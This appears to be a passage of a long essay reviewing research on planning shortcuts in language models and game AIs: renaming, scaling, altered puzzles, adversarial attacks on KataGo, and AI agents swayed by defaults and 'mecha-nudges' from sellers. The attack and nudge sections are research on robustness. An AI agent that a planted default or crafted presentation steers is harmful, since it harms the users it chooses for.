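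When the tasks were renamed, DeepSeek-R1 lost only 9 of the 71 it had solved in the Spanner and Childsnack domains, but 55 of the 86 in the other six domains. Spanner and Childsnack both involve repeating much the same actions. In Spanner, an agent collects spanners and uses them to tighten nuts at a gate, so a planner can follow the rule "pick up every spanner before going to the gate". DeepSeek-R1 may have found such a rule despite the new names. Such a rule can also beat search. LAMA, a widely used classical planner that relies on search, solved only 15 of the 45 Spanner tasks, while GPT-5 solved them all.

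A model that relied on memory might still do well if it could recognize the domain despite the random names. Gemini 3.1 Pro often named the original domain in its written reasoning, for example by identifying a task about pushing things around a grid as Sokoban. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport and Floortile (in which robots paint a floor), but never Spanner, Childsnack, Rovers or Miconic.

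With random names in place of the original ones, the model solved seven fewer tasks in the four domains it identified (97, down from 104) and seven fewer in the four it didn't (134, down from 141). These figures don't suggest that recognition explained the model's success, because the loss should then have been much larger in the domains it didn't identify. However, chance could easily affect differences this small, since the model solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with the original ones. The model might also have recognised a domain without writing so.

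This is good evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning doesn't depend on particular words. But the model could still be using other shortcuts, such as unstacking every tower, which works just as well with random names.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also needed much more reasoning for the renamed tasks. It sometimes reached its 65,536-token limit, which may have caused some of its failures. McCoy and colleagues similarly found that o1-preview kept its accuracy on an unfamiliar kind of acronym by writing more.

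Renaming lowers a model's performance more when the model has less room to reason. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, replacing more of the names each time, and limited its output to 2,048 tokens. The model solved 27 problems with the original names, 25 with a quarter of the names replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three quarters and 16 with all of them. It never refused to answer, and the extra failures came from malformed or illegal actions. Because the problems were otherwise identical, the renaming must have caused the decline, though 40 problems are too few to measure precisely how large the effect is.

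Bohnet and colleagues disguised Blocksworld more thoroughly by restating it as a problem about graphs. The table became a root node, each tower a branch, and the actions operations that attach and detach nodes. Of 124 problems, Gemini 3 Pro found valid plans for 43 in their usual form and 41 as graphs.

The model did not always solve the same problems in both forms. When the problems were presented as graphs, it failed one of the easiest but solved one that needed 1,284 steps, which it had failed in the usual form. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the two versions may lead the model to reason in partly different ways. Chance is a simpler explanation, because the model solved large problems only intermittently in both forms.

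### Making the problem larger

In Miconic, one of Corrêa and colleagues' eight domains, a lift takes up to 470 passengers to their floors. It can carry them one at a time, so finding a plan is trivial, and each of the three classical planners solved all 45 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 36 and GPT-5 solved 35. These models almost certainly had a rule that works, so their errors probably came from applying it over hundreds of steps. However, one of GPT-5's valid plans for this domain has 1,729 steps.

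Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) started a public argument about such failures with *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles that they could enlarge one piece at a time. In each puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. In the Towers of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which require 127 and 255 moves. Near that point, the models also started to write less reasoning, although they were mostly well below their 64,000-token limit.

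The researchers then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. This did not help, which suggests the difficulty lay in execution.

A model's accuracy on whole puzzles can collapse even if its accuracy per move stays the same. Suppose a model gets each Tower of Hanoi move right 99% of the time. Its chance of a perfect solution is 73% with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.003% with ten, because the number of moves roughly doubles with each disk. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve, so it seems to have become less accurate per move on the larger puzzle.

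Alex Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a paper largely written by Claude Opus, that a Tower of Hanoi solution takes about ten tokens per move. Twelve disks therefore need about 41,000 tokens, but thirteen need about 82,000, which is more than the models could write. Models also sometimes stopped partway through a long solution and explained that the pattern continued.

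Lawsen's other main objection was that Shojaee and colleagues had included impossible River Crossing puzzles and counted the models' answers to them as failures. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat that holds *k* people can take *N* pairs across only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. The puzzles with six or more pairs were therefore impossible, because the boat held only three people.

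Lawsen was right about the impossible crossings and the largest Hanoi puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles from a revised version, but the main result didn't depend on them. With eight disks, models typically made their first wrong move around move 40, long before they ran out of tokens. In River Crossing, they mostly failed with only three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves. Lawsen acknowledged that the Hanoi collapse came well before the token limit and suggested that the models stopped early, but that doesn't explain a wrong move near the start.

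Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were few trials. This is compatible with the collapse, since the models could write the algorithm but could not reliably apply it step by step hundreds of times.

The number of moves is also a poor guide to difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five-disk Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, yet failed on a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. This would fit the ecological account, but they did not measure how common either puzzle is, so this is an explanation after the fact.

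### Choosing one move at a time

The 8-puzzle, a smaller version of the 15 puzzle, has only 181,440 solvable arrangements, and none needs more than 31 moves. A computer can search all of them almost instantly. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave 50 of these puzzles to four models that could not run code. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% on its first attempt when the prompt demonstrated a search procedure and 8% when the prompt gave only the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a single puzzle under any of the prompts.

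A model that failed could try up to three more times, each time starting from the last legal position it had reached. GPT-5-Thinking raised its success rate to 68% when given a description of its mistake and the length of the shortest solution. The puzzles it solved took an average of 24 minutes, 75,000 tokens and 49 moves, when 21 moves would have been enough.

A model can struggle with eight sliding tiles even though another in the same family can rearrange dozens of blocks, because sliding one tile into place often disturbs others already in place. A planner therefore can't easily split the puzzle into separate parts. The right training can overcome this, as Bhatia's small network showed on the 15 puzzle. More recent language models would probably also do better, given GPT-6 Astra's results on the Tower of London puzzle without any written reasoning.

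Schepanowski and Ling then removed the need to keep track of the board. At each turn, they showed the model the current position, its previous move and a list of legal moves to choose from. No model solved any puzzle in up to 50 turns, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every trial.

The test itself may have caused some of the failures that they see as evidence of weak planning. Like a hill-climbing program, a model that receives only the current board and its last move can't continue a plan it made three turns ago or avoid positions it no longer has a record of.

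Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also found that models did worse when they acted step by step. They described planning tasks in ordinary English and checked every action against a hidden formal version of the task. When a model had to write a complete plan, the best combination of model and prompting method solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When it had to act through software tools, and any illegal action ended the attempt, the best result was 40%.

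In principle, acting step by step should be no harder, because an agent could use its tools to read the whole description, make a complete plan and carry it out one action at a time. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues proved that such an agent would do at least as well as the model whose plan it used if it had enough tool calls, and their limits were high enough. The models could also check the current state between actions but mostly did not, and illegal actions ended most of the failed attempts. More elaborate prompting did not reliably help, even though some methods used up to 22 times as many tokens.

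### Shortest plans for very tall towers

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, so their results don't show whether a model planned efficiently or took every tower apart. Bohnet and colleagues checked whether Gemini 3 Pro's Blocksworld plans were as short as possible.

In most of their problems, the goal is to stack certain blocks, and no starting tower contains more than one of these goal blocks. This makes it easy to calculate the length of the shortest plan. They count lifting and setting down separately, so each move takes two steps. Every block on top of a goal block has to move out of the way, and every goal block except the bottom one has to move onto the new stack. The shortest plan therefore has

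2 × (number of blocks on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

steps. One of their problems has 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Block 3 is under seven other blocks and block 16 is under three. The shortest plan has 2 × (7 + 3) + 2 × (2 − 1) = 22 steps, and Gemini 3 Pro found a plan of that length. Unstacking every tower first would have taken 90 steps, because 44 of the blocks are not on the table at the start.

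So the model does not always use the crude rule, but it doesn't need to search either, because uncovering each goal block and then stacking the goal blocks in order gives the shortest plan for any problem of this kind. The summaries of the model's reasoning match this procedure almost exactly. For the 50-block problem, the model listed the seven blocks above block 3 and the three above block 16, then cleared them in turn.

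Successful attempts used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, whatever the size of the problem. At this rate, a 22-step plan takes about 1,000 tokens and a 500-step plan about 23,500. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model simulates an algorithm step by step. Comparing many alternative plans would usually take much more reasoning per step as problems grew, so the steady rate suggests that the model followed one procedure throughout.

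Gemini 3 Pro solved much larger problems than the two classical planners in the comparison. One of them, LAMA, solved none of the high-tower problems with towers of more than about 33 blocks, while Gemini solved one with towers of over 300 blocks in the minimum 619 steps. However, the classical planners had only 60 seconds per problem, compared with 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. They are also general-purpose programs with no built-in rule for Blocksworld. A short program that applied the uncovering rule would solve all of these high-tower problems almost instantly.

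### Two goal blocks in each tower

Bohnet and colleagues write that models track the theoretical optimum with "near-perfect precision". This fairly describes the valid plans in two of their four problem sets, but not the results as a whole. The table gives Gemini 3 Pro's results from their appendix for problems in the usual Blocksworld form.

| Problem set | What grows | Valid plans | Optimal plans |
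|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge | Number of towers, their height and the number of goal blocks | 16 of 33 | 16 |
| High Towers | Height of the towers | 13 of 48 | 13 |
| Harvest | Number of towers, with one goal block in each | 14 of 43 | 9 |
| Interleaved Harvest | Number of towers, with two goal blocks in each | 18 of 50 | 5 |

Overall, the model found a valid plan for 61 of the 174 problems and an optimal plan for 43. These rates depend heavily on how many enormous problems each set contains, so they are weak evidence of how often the model would succeed on problems of ordinary size.

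The last two rows are the best test of a change in structure. The main text reports a success rate of about 58% on both, but the appendix gives 33% for Harvest and 36% for Interleaved Harvest. Either way, adding a second goal block to each tower did not reduce the share of problems the model solved, but it did make the plans less efficient. The share of all problems with an optimal plan fell from 21% to 10%, and the share of valid plans that were optimal fell from 64% to 28%.

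When a tower contains two goal blocks, a planner has to remove the upper one to reach the lower one. In the shortest plan, the upper block goes straight onto the new stack. Putting it on the table first wastes two steps per tower. The model's 13 valid but non-optimal plans wasted between 2.5 and 5 steps per tower, so this detour could account for much of the waste, but not all.

These results largely fit the ecological prediction. The uncovering rule gave optimal plans of over 600 steps when the layout suited it. But with two goal blocks per tower, the model used 110 steps on a problem with only eight towers, when 84 would have been enough. The failure was also mild, as expected in a domain where every move can be reversed.

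The prediction doesn't explain all of the results. Five of the 14 valid Harvest plans were longer than necessary even though the layout suited the rule, and one had 456 steps when 268 would have been enough. The model also found optimal plans for interleaved problems with 28 and 72 towers, so it sometimes used a better method than its usual one. Bohnet and colleagues did not report how its reasoning differed in those cases.

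### Chess positions that no game would produce

Researchers can estimate how familiar a chess position is to a model without access to the model's training data. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested models on 1,500 positions of three kinds. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The researchers made nearby positions by playing ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position and discarding any position found in the database. They made random positions by scattering the kings and up to ten other pieces per side across the board.

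With little or no reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash chose an illegal move in 0.2% of familiar positions, 8.2% of nearby ones and 51.6% of random ones. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 2.2%, 17% and 72%. The rules for moving pieces are the same in all three kinds of position, so a model that applied them reliably should not have shown such a steep increase.

Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that they could not vary familiarity independently of a position's other features. For example, in a random position the player to move may already be in check, which makes most ordinary moves illegal. Claude's illegal-move rate also includes answers that were not written in valid chess notation. The result is good evidence that models without much reasoning depend on familiar patterns, but it doesn't measure how much of the increase comes from unfamiliarity alone.

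Reasoning helped considerably. The researchers measured a move's quality by how many hundredths of a pawn it worsened the player's position, according to a strong chess program, and scored an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. When GPT-5 went from minimal to moderate reasoning, its average loss fell from about 51 to 12 in familiar positions and from about 846 to 299 in random ones. It used around 17,000 tokens per random position, five times as many as for a familiar one.

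Pleiss and colleagues take this as a sign that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. The average loss in random positions was 16 times the loss in familiar ones with minimal reasoning, and 25 times with moderate reasoning. But the ratio grew only because the loss in familiar positions, which was already small, fell by a larger proportion. Moderate reasoning reduced the loss by about 547 in random positions and 40 in familiar ones. A model that only retrieved known positions would have had little to retrieve in the random ones, so the large improvement there suggests that the reasoning did some calculation. The remaining loss of 299 in random positions is still about as bad as giving away a knight on every move.

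### Problems with no solution

A small change to a problem can make its goal impossible to reach. A complete search can detect this when the number of states is finite, because it eventually runs out of states to try. A simple rule for producing plans may have no step that detects when no plan exists.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included 10 unsolvable tasks among their 50, and their instructions allowed models to say that a task was unsolvable. The models recognised these tasks as unsolvable in fewer than 10% of attempts. They also almost never declared a solvable task impossible, so they usually attempted a plan whether or not one existed. In earlier work that the study cites, o1-preview recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems. The models in the new study included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly old model, so the best current models may do better.

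Lawsen objected that models had received zero marks on River Crossing for correctly recognising that the puzzles were unsolvable, but gave no examples of models doing so. Scoring the impossible puzzles as planning failures was wrong, but the low detection rates elsewhere make it doubtful that many models had noticed the puzzles were impossible.

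## When the task is built to defeat the shortcut

Renaming or enlarging a problem may or may not break a planner's rule, but an adversary keeps changing the problem until the rule breaks. A planner's average success is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against an adversary. Suppose a rule fails on one legal problem in a million. A researcher who tests it on 1,000 random problems has a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. An adversary who can run the rule on ten million problems will find about ten failures, and can then use one of them every time.

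### Estimates that point the wrong way

Some problems mislead a planner even without an opponent, because of how their domain works. Classical planners often get their heuristic function by simplifying the problem. An action normally makes some facts true and others false, but in the simplified problem facts never become false, so a box that moves from one square to the next counts as being on both. Researchers write *h*⁺ for the length of the shortest plan in this simplified problem. It never exceeds the length of the shortest real plan, because every real plan also works in the simplified problem.

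An open Sokoban room has four rows and seven columns, and each of its two marked squares needs a box. In the top row, box B is in column 2 and one marked square is in column 4. In the second row, box A is in column 4, directly below that marked square, and the other marked square is in column 6.

The solution is to push A right twice and B right twice. But a planner that takes the closest box first and pushes it to the nearest marked square will push A up. This fills a marked square in one move but makes the level unsolvable, because both boxes are now against the top wall and the player would have to stand inside the wall to push one down.

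The table compares two estimates. The first adds up each box's distance to its nearest marked square, and the second is *h*⁺, counting only pushes.

| Position | Sum of distances | *h*⁺ | Pushes really needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| After pushing A right | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After pushing A up | 2 | No plan exists | No plan exists |
| After pushing B left, into the corner | 4 | 3 | No plan exists |

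The fatal push upwards scores better under the sum of distances. *h*⁺ detects that mistake, because even in the simplified problem no box can leave the top wall. But it doesn't detect the mistake with B. Once B is stuck in the corner, only one usable box remains for the two marked squares. In the simplified problem, A can still fill both, because it counts as being everywhere it has been.

*Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2011) studies how often *h*⁺ misleads a search in 30 planning domains. Besides dead ends that *h*⁺ does not detect, it covers two milder problems. At a *local minimum*, every route to a better estimate first passes through worse ones. On a *bench*, the estimate stays the same for a while before it improves.

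The harm depends on how far away the next better state can be. Suppose each state allows ten actions and a better state is never more than three actions away. Searching outwards then examines at most 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 states per improvement, or 55,500 for 50 improvements. If the better state can be 20 actions away, a single improvement may require examining more than 10²⁰ states.

Hoffmann proved that in 12 of the 30 domains, the variant of hill-climbing that searches outwards for a better state would solve every problem in polynomial time if it had *h*⁺. Even an adversary couldn't design a problem within the rules of these domains that would make this search take exponentially long with *h*⁺. Computing *h*⁺ exactly is NP-hard, however, so real planners approximate it.

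### Beating KataGo without playing well

Nobody has such a guarantee for Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and its search uses both to explore what might happen next. The number of *visits* measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

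Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This adversary had no access to the weights of KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position and used it during search to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started from random weights and would have lost every game to the full-strength program, so the researchers first trained it against early, weaker versions of KataGo and gradually made the opponent stronger.

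The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the outcome was still open, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Researchers then trained a new adversary against the repaired version of KataGo, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. This adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

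The second adversary also worked against KataGo without the ban on passing. It won all 1,000 games when KataGo did not search and 97% when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. In tests of 50 games each, the adversary won 82% when KataGo used one million visits and 72% when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer.

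The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs, so its wins come from a specific weakness in KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned to exploit the same weakness by studying the adversary's games. Pelrine then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without help from a computer, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have used the method against several other leading programs.

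In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on these attacks, KataGo's developer suggested that such rings are rare when the program plays itself. KataGo therefore has little data on them, and what it learns from ordinary fights between groups doesn't carry over well enough. The ecological account would predict this, since KataGo's own games were its training environment.

### Three defences

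Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness. The first came from KataGo's developer, who from December 2022 started a small share of the program's practice games, initially 0.08%, from positions with rings. In the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it.

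The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge a group's safety locally, a method that would fail on large rings. The researchers therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

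The first two defences worked well against the attacks used in training, and the original adversary rarely beat the vision transformer. The table shows how each defended program performed against new attackers trained to beat it.

| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's wins | KataGo's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same program | "Gift" | 91% | 512 |
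| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the final round | 42% | 65,536 |
| The same program | Ring, from a separate attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

The vision transformer also failed, so convolution can't be the only cause. The other ring attacks differ in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People find all the variants about equally easy to defend against, but a network that had learned to handle some still lost to others.

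In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones, predicting that it will make up for them by recapturing, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. According to KataGo's developer, similar shapes come up fairly often in ordinary games, where this rule makes no difference, and the network's predictions in these positions don't change when the rule does. This is closer than the ring attack to the errors that Tversky and Kahneman studied, because the position resembles a harmless one.

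These results support the worry that new training problems bring new regularities for an adversary to exploit, but they don't show that the ecological remedy is hopeless. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so training was limited by the supply of varied attacks. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster methods of finding attacks might make it possible to cover enough variants. They also propose training against a population of different opponents instead of copies of the same program.

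### Why more search helped only partly

A complete search would find the right move however bad the network's estimates were, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many to search. Ten million visits would cover only four moves ahead if KataGo considered 30 moves in every position, and about 22 if it considered two. KataGo therefore searches deeply only where its network narrows the choice. When the network evaluates a ring incorrectly, its estimates can steer the search away from the moves that matter and give wrong values to the positions the search does reach.

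This may explain why search stops some attacks more easily than others. KataGo's developer describes the "gift" as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which a moderate search can overcome. Capturing a ring usually takes more moves. Even so, more search greatly weakened some ring attacks. The separate attacker that won 81% of games against 512 visits won only 4% against 4,096. *Beyond the Board* reports that the ring attacker's success against the December 2023 program fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536.

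More search also makes an attack harder to develop, because the attacker must train against a slower opponent. Beating the program from the nine rounds at 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times the computation needed at 256. Search therefore limits the damage from a bad estimate, but an attacker with enough computation can often still find a mistake that the search doesn't reach.

### Old solutions to altered puzzles

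People also keep using a familiar method when a better one is available. *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving* (2023) describes a 1942 experiment in which the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave participants 11 problems about measuring water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, you can measure 100 units by filling the second jar, then pouring out enough to fill the first jar once and the third twice. The same method gets 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3, but it is quicker to fill the first jar and pour out 3 units. Participants who had got used to the longer method tended to stick with it.

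This habit wastes effort but still works, like taking apart a whole Blocksworld tower to move one block. But if the jars held 28, 76 and 3 units and the target were 25, the long method would leave 42, which is wrong. Puzzles altered to test language models are usually changed in this second way, so that the familiar method gives a wrong answer.

*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) looked for something closer to Luchins's effect by putting worked examples in the prompts of GPT-4o and two Llama models. The examples improved accuracy and didn't change how many steps the models took. The paper still concludes that the models have mental sets, because they needed several steps for simple problems. That is weak evidence, since it doesn't show that a habit carried over from earlier problems.

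There is better evidence of habits learned in training. One puzzle in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* is a small planning problem. An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to determine whether they can all become the same colour.

Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the gap between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons end up one colour, the other two counts are both 0, so the gap between them must have been a multiple of 3 from the start. The starting gaps are 2, 2 and 4, and none of these is a multiple of 3, so the chameleons can't all end up one colour.

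The edited puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off, and after 15 meetings every chameleon is maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it reused the argument from the original puzzle and never gave this plan. Across 97 edited puzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer with almost exactly the original solution 22 times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 20 times.

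Every model did better when the edited puzzles were reworded to look less like the originals. On a subset of 64 puzzles, o1's score rose from 50% to 59% and o3's from 75% to 80%. This suggests that resemblance to the originals caused some of the errors. But o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the new versions, which the researchers then checked and sometimes edited, so the new wording may also have been easier for models to follow.

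In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave models and people the same altered riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models averaged 85% on 30 original riddles and 51% on the altered ones. The 100 human participants scored 51% on the originals and 81% on the altered ones.

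About 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick. In a test of whether memory was responsible, the models had to continue each original riddle from its first 40%. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. The models might do better with extended reasoning, which they did not use here, or without the question "How is this possible?", which invites a search for a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro already avoided most of these errors.

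A model can write out correct reasoning and still give a remembered answer. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes a model that correctly worked out that the answer to an altered math problem was −1. The model then argued that a number of feet can't be negative and changed its answer to 20, the answer to the original problem. It is reasonable to doubt a negative length, but that doesn't explain why the model chose 20. Models gave the original answers more often on older test sets, which are more likely to be in their training data.

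### Passing the test with another shortcut

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many language models recommended walking. In planning terms, washing the car has the precondition that the car is at the car wash, and walking there doesn't satisfy it.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking. The preference fell with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking a short way is sensible. The need for the car only shifted the models towards driving by roughly the same amount at every distance. Six of the seven preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

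Nothing should outweigh a precondition, just as nothing can outweigh the first cue in take-the-best when the weights are non-compensatory. These models behaved as if they added the precondition to other considerations, and a short distance was enough to outweigh it. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, usually chose to drive, but its preference also varied with distance. It got the answer right because it had little preference for walking even to a nearby coffee shop.

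Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the constraint, for example by replacing a couch with a lamp that a person can carry. When the constraint applied, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the option that respected it every time, but it also chose that option in 18% of trials where the constraint was absent. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 92% and 31%, and for human raters 96% and 10%. All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. If the test had included only questions where the constraint applied, a model that always chose the cautious option would have received a perfect score.

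In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,145 requests that each contained a trap, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap 55% of the time and GPT-5.5 46% of the time. The researchers had kept requests that a strong model failed, so these figures describe something close to a worst case, not everyday use. In 44% of cases, GLM-5.1 pointed out the broken precondition but still produced a plan that depended on it.

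### Accepting the default

The way a task presents its options can also trigger a shortcut. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, tested this with a game that psychologists designed for people. The player chooses one of several baskets, which hold different numbers of each type of prize. The player knows how many points each prize is worth but usually has to spend 2 points to reveal how many of one prize a basket contains.

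In half of the games in one experiment, the player could first accept a default, which was the basket with the most prizes. This is the best basket if all the prizes are worth the same, but it can be a bad choice otherwise. If a gold prize is worth 28 points and a silver one 2, a basket with 3 gold and 9 silver prizes is worth 102 points, while one with 7 gold and 2 silver has fewer prizes but is worth 200.

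The researchers' earlier preprint, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), reports average earnings after subtracting the costs of revealing information. The models it tested are now old.

| Player | Points without a default | Points with a default | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 160.9 | 174.9 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 162.7 | 179.5 | 16.8 |
| o3-mini | 158.9 | 179.5 | 20.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148.3 | 179.5 | 31.3 |
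| GPT-4o mini | 143.0 | 179.5 | 36.6 |

When there was a default, all four models averaged 179.54 points, exactly what they would have earned by accepting it every time. Accepting the default worked well in these games. It earned more than people did by checking for themselves, and came close to the 183.64 points that the preprint gives for optimal play. But the rule works only as long as whoever sets the default chooses a good basket. Someone who wanted the agent to choose badly could make a poor basket the default.

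The 2026 paper found that models were typically much more sensitive than people to such cues, earning more when a cue was helpful and less when it wasn't. Newer reasoning models were less affected but used substantially more computation. Total scores can hide the problem. In PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, Cherep notes that agents often differ more in how they play than in what they earn.

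Sellers have an obvious reason to exploit AI agents, although nobody in these experiments was trying to. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh use the term "mecha-nudging" for changes in presentation that sway AI agents without making the choice noticeably worse for people. They developed a way to measure these changes and applied it to more than six million product listings on Etsy.

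## Combining a learned heuristic with complete search and plan checking

KataGo's search could only partly correct its network's mistakes, because Go has too many positions to search completely. When a problem is small enough to search completely, a learned estimate affects only the order in which the search explores states, so a bad estimate slows the search but can't make it miss a plan.

If a problem has a finite number of states and a valid plan exists, greedy best-first search will reach a goal whatever the heuristic's estimates are. The search explores the start state first, and each time it explores a state, it adds any new successors to a list of states to explore. As long as some state along the valid plan is unexplored, the first such state directly follows an explored one, so it is on the list. The list therefore can't run out before the search reaches a goal. Since the search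 never explores a state twice, it needs at most as many steps as there are states.

### A detour in Sokoban

For example, in the Sokoban room with boxes A and B, B starts against the top wall and A starts one row lower. The estimate is again the sum of each box's distance to its nearest marked square.

Two of the six possible first pushes lower this estimate from 3 to 2. One is pushing A up, which makes the level unsolvable, and the other is pushing B right, which is correct. Suppose the search tries A first.

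| Step | Pushes made so far | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 3 | Six possible pushes |
| 2 | A up | 2 | Four possible pushes |
| 3 | A up, B right | 1 | No possible push |
| 4 | B right | 2 | Search continues from here |
| 5 | B right twice | 1 | Search continues from here |
| 6 | B right twice, A right | 1 | Search continues from here |
| 7 | B right twice, A right twice | 0 | Goal |

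At step 3, the boxes are side by side against the top wall and neither can move. Hill-climbing would stop there, but best-first search goes back to pushing B right, which has been on its list since step 1, so the detour takes two of its seven steps.

Even a very bad estimate could not delay this search for long. Once A is in the top row, both boxes must stay there, and two boxes can occupy the row's seven squares in only 21 ways. After trying them all, the search would return to the right path. But in a large problem, a misleading region can contain more states than any computer could explore, and the planner runs out of time or memory before it gets back.

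### Language models as authors of heuristics

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write the heuristic as a Python function. For each domain, a model wrote 25 candidates. The researchers ran each one in a greedy best-first search on small training tasks, then tested the best one on larger tasks, 720 in total across eight domains. They also had models plan directly on the same 720 tasks.

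| Method | Tasks solved, of 720 |
|---|---|
| Search in Python, heuristic by DeepSeek-R1 | 373 |
| Baseline planner in C++ | 295 |
| Search in Python, standard heuristic | 243 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro planning directly | 202 |
| DeepSeek-R1 planning directly | 174 |
| DeepSeek-V3 planning directly | 48 |

DeepSeek-R1 was thus more than twice as successful when it wrote the heuristic as when it wrote the plans. The gain over the standard heuristic, an approximation of *h*⁺ called FF, did not extend to Sokoban. The models that wrote plans directly are also old, and the frontier models that Corrêa and colleagues tested later would do much better.

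One of the functions for the Spanner domain contains a shortcut that can make even a complete search fail. It looks for an agent named "bob" and returns infinity if it finds none. A wrong finite estimate only delays the search, but planners normally treat an infinite estimate as a sign that the goal is unreachable and discard the state. If someone renamed the agent, the planner could discard the initial state of a solvable task and stop without finding a plan.

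Some combinations of language models and search are incomplete. Katz, Kokel and colleagues point out in *Planning in the LLM Era* that some earlier systems called a language model at every step of the search. This was so slow that their designers had to limit the search's depth or width, which could make it miss plans. Writing the heuristic once, as code, avoids those calls.

### Doing without the search

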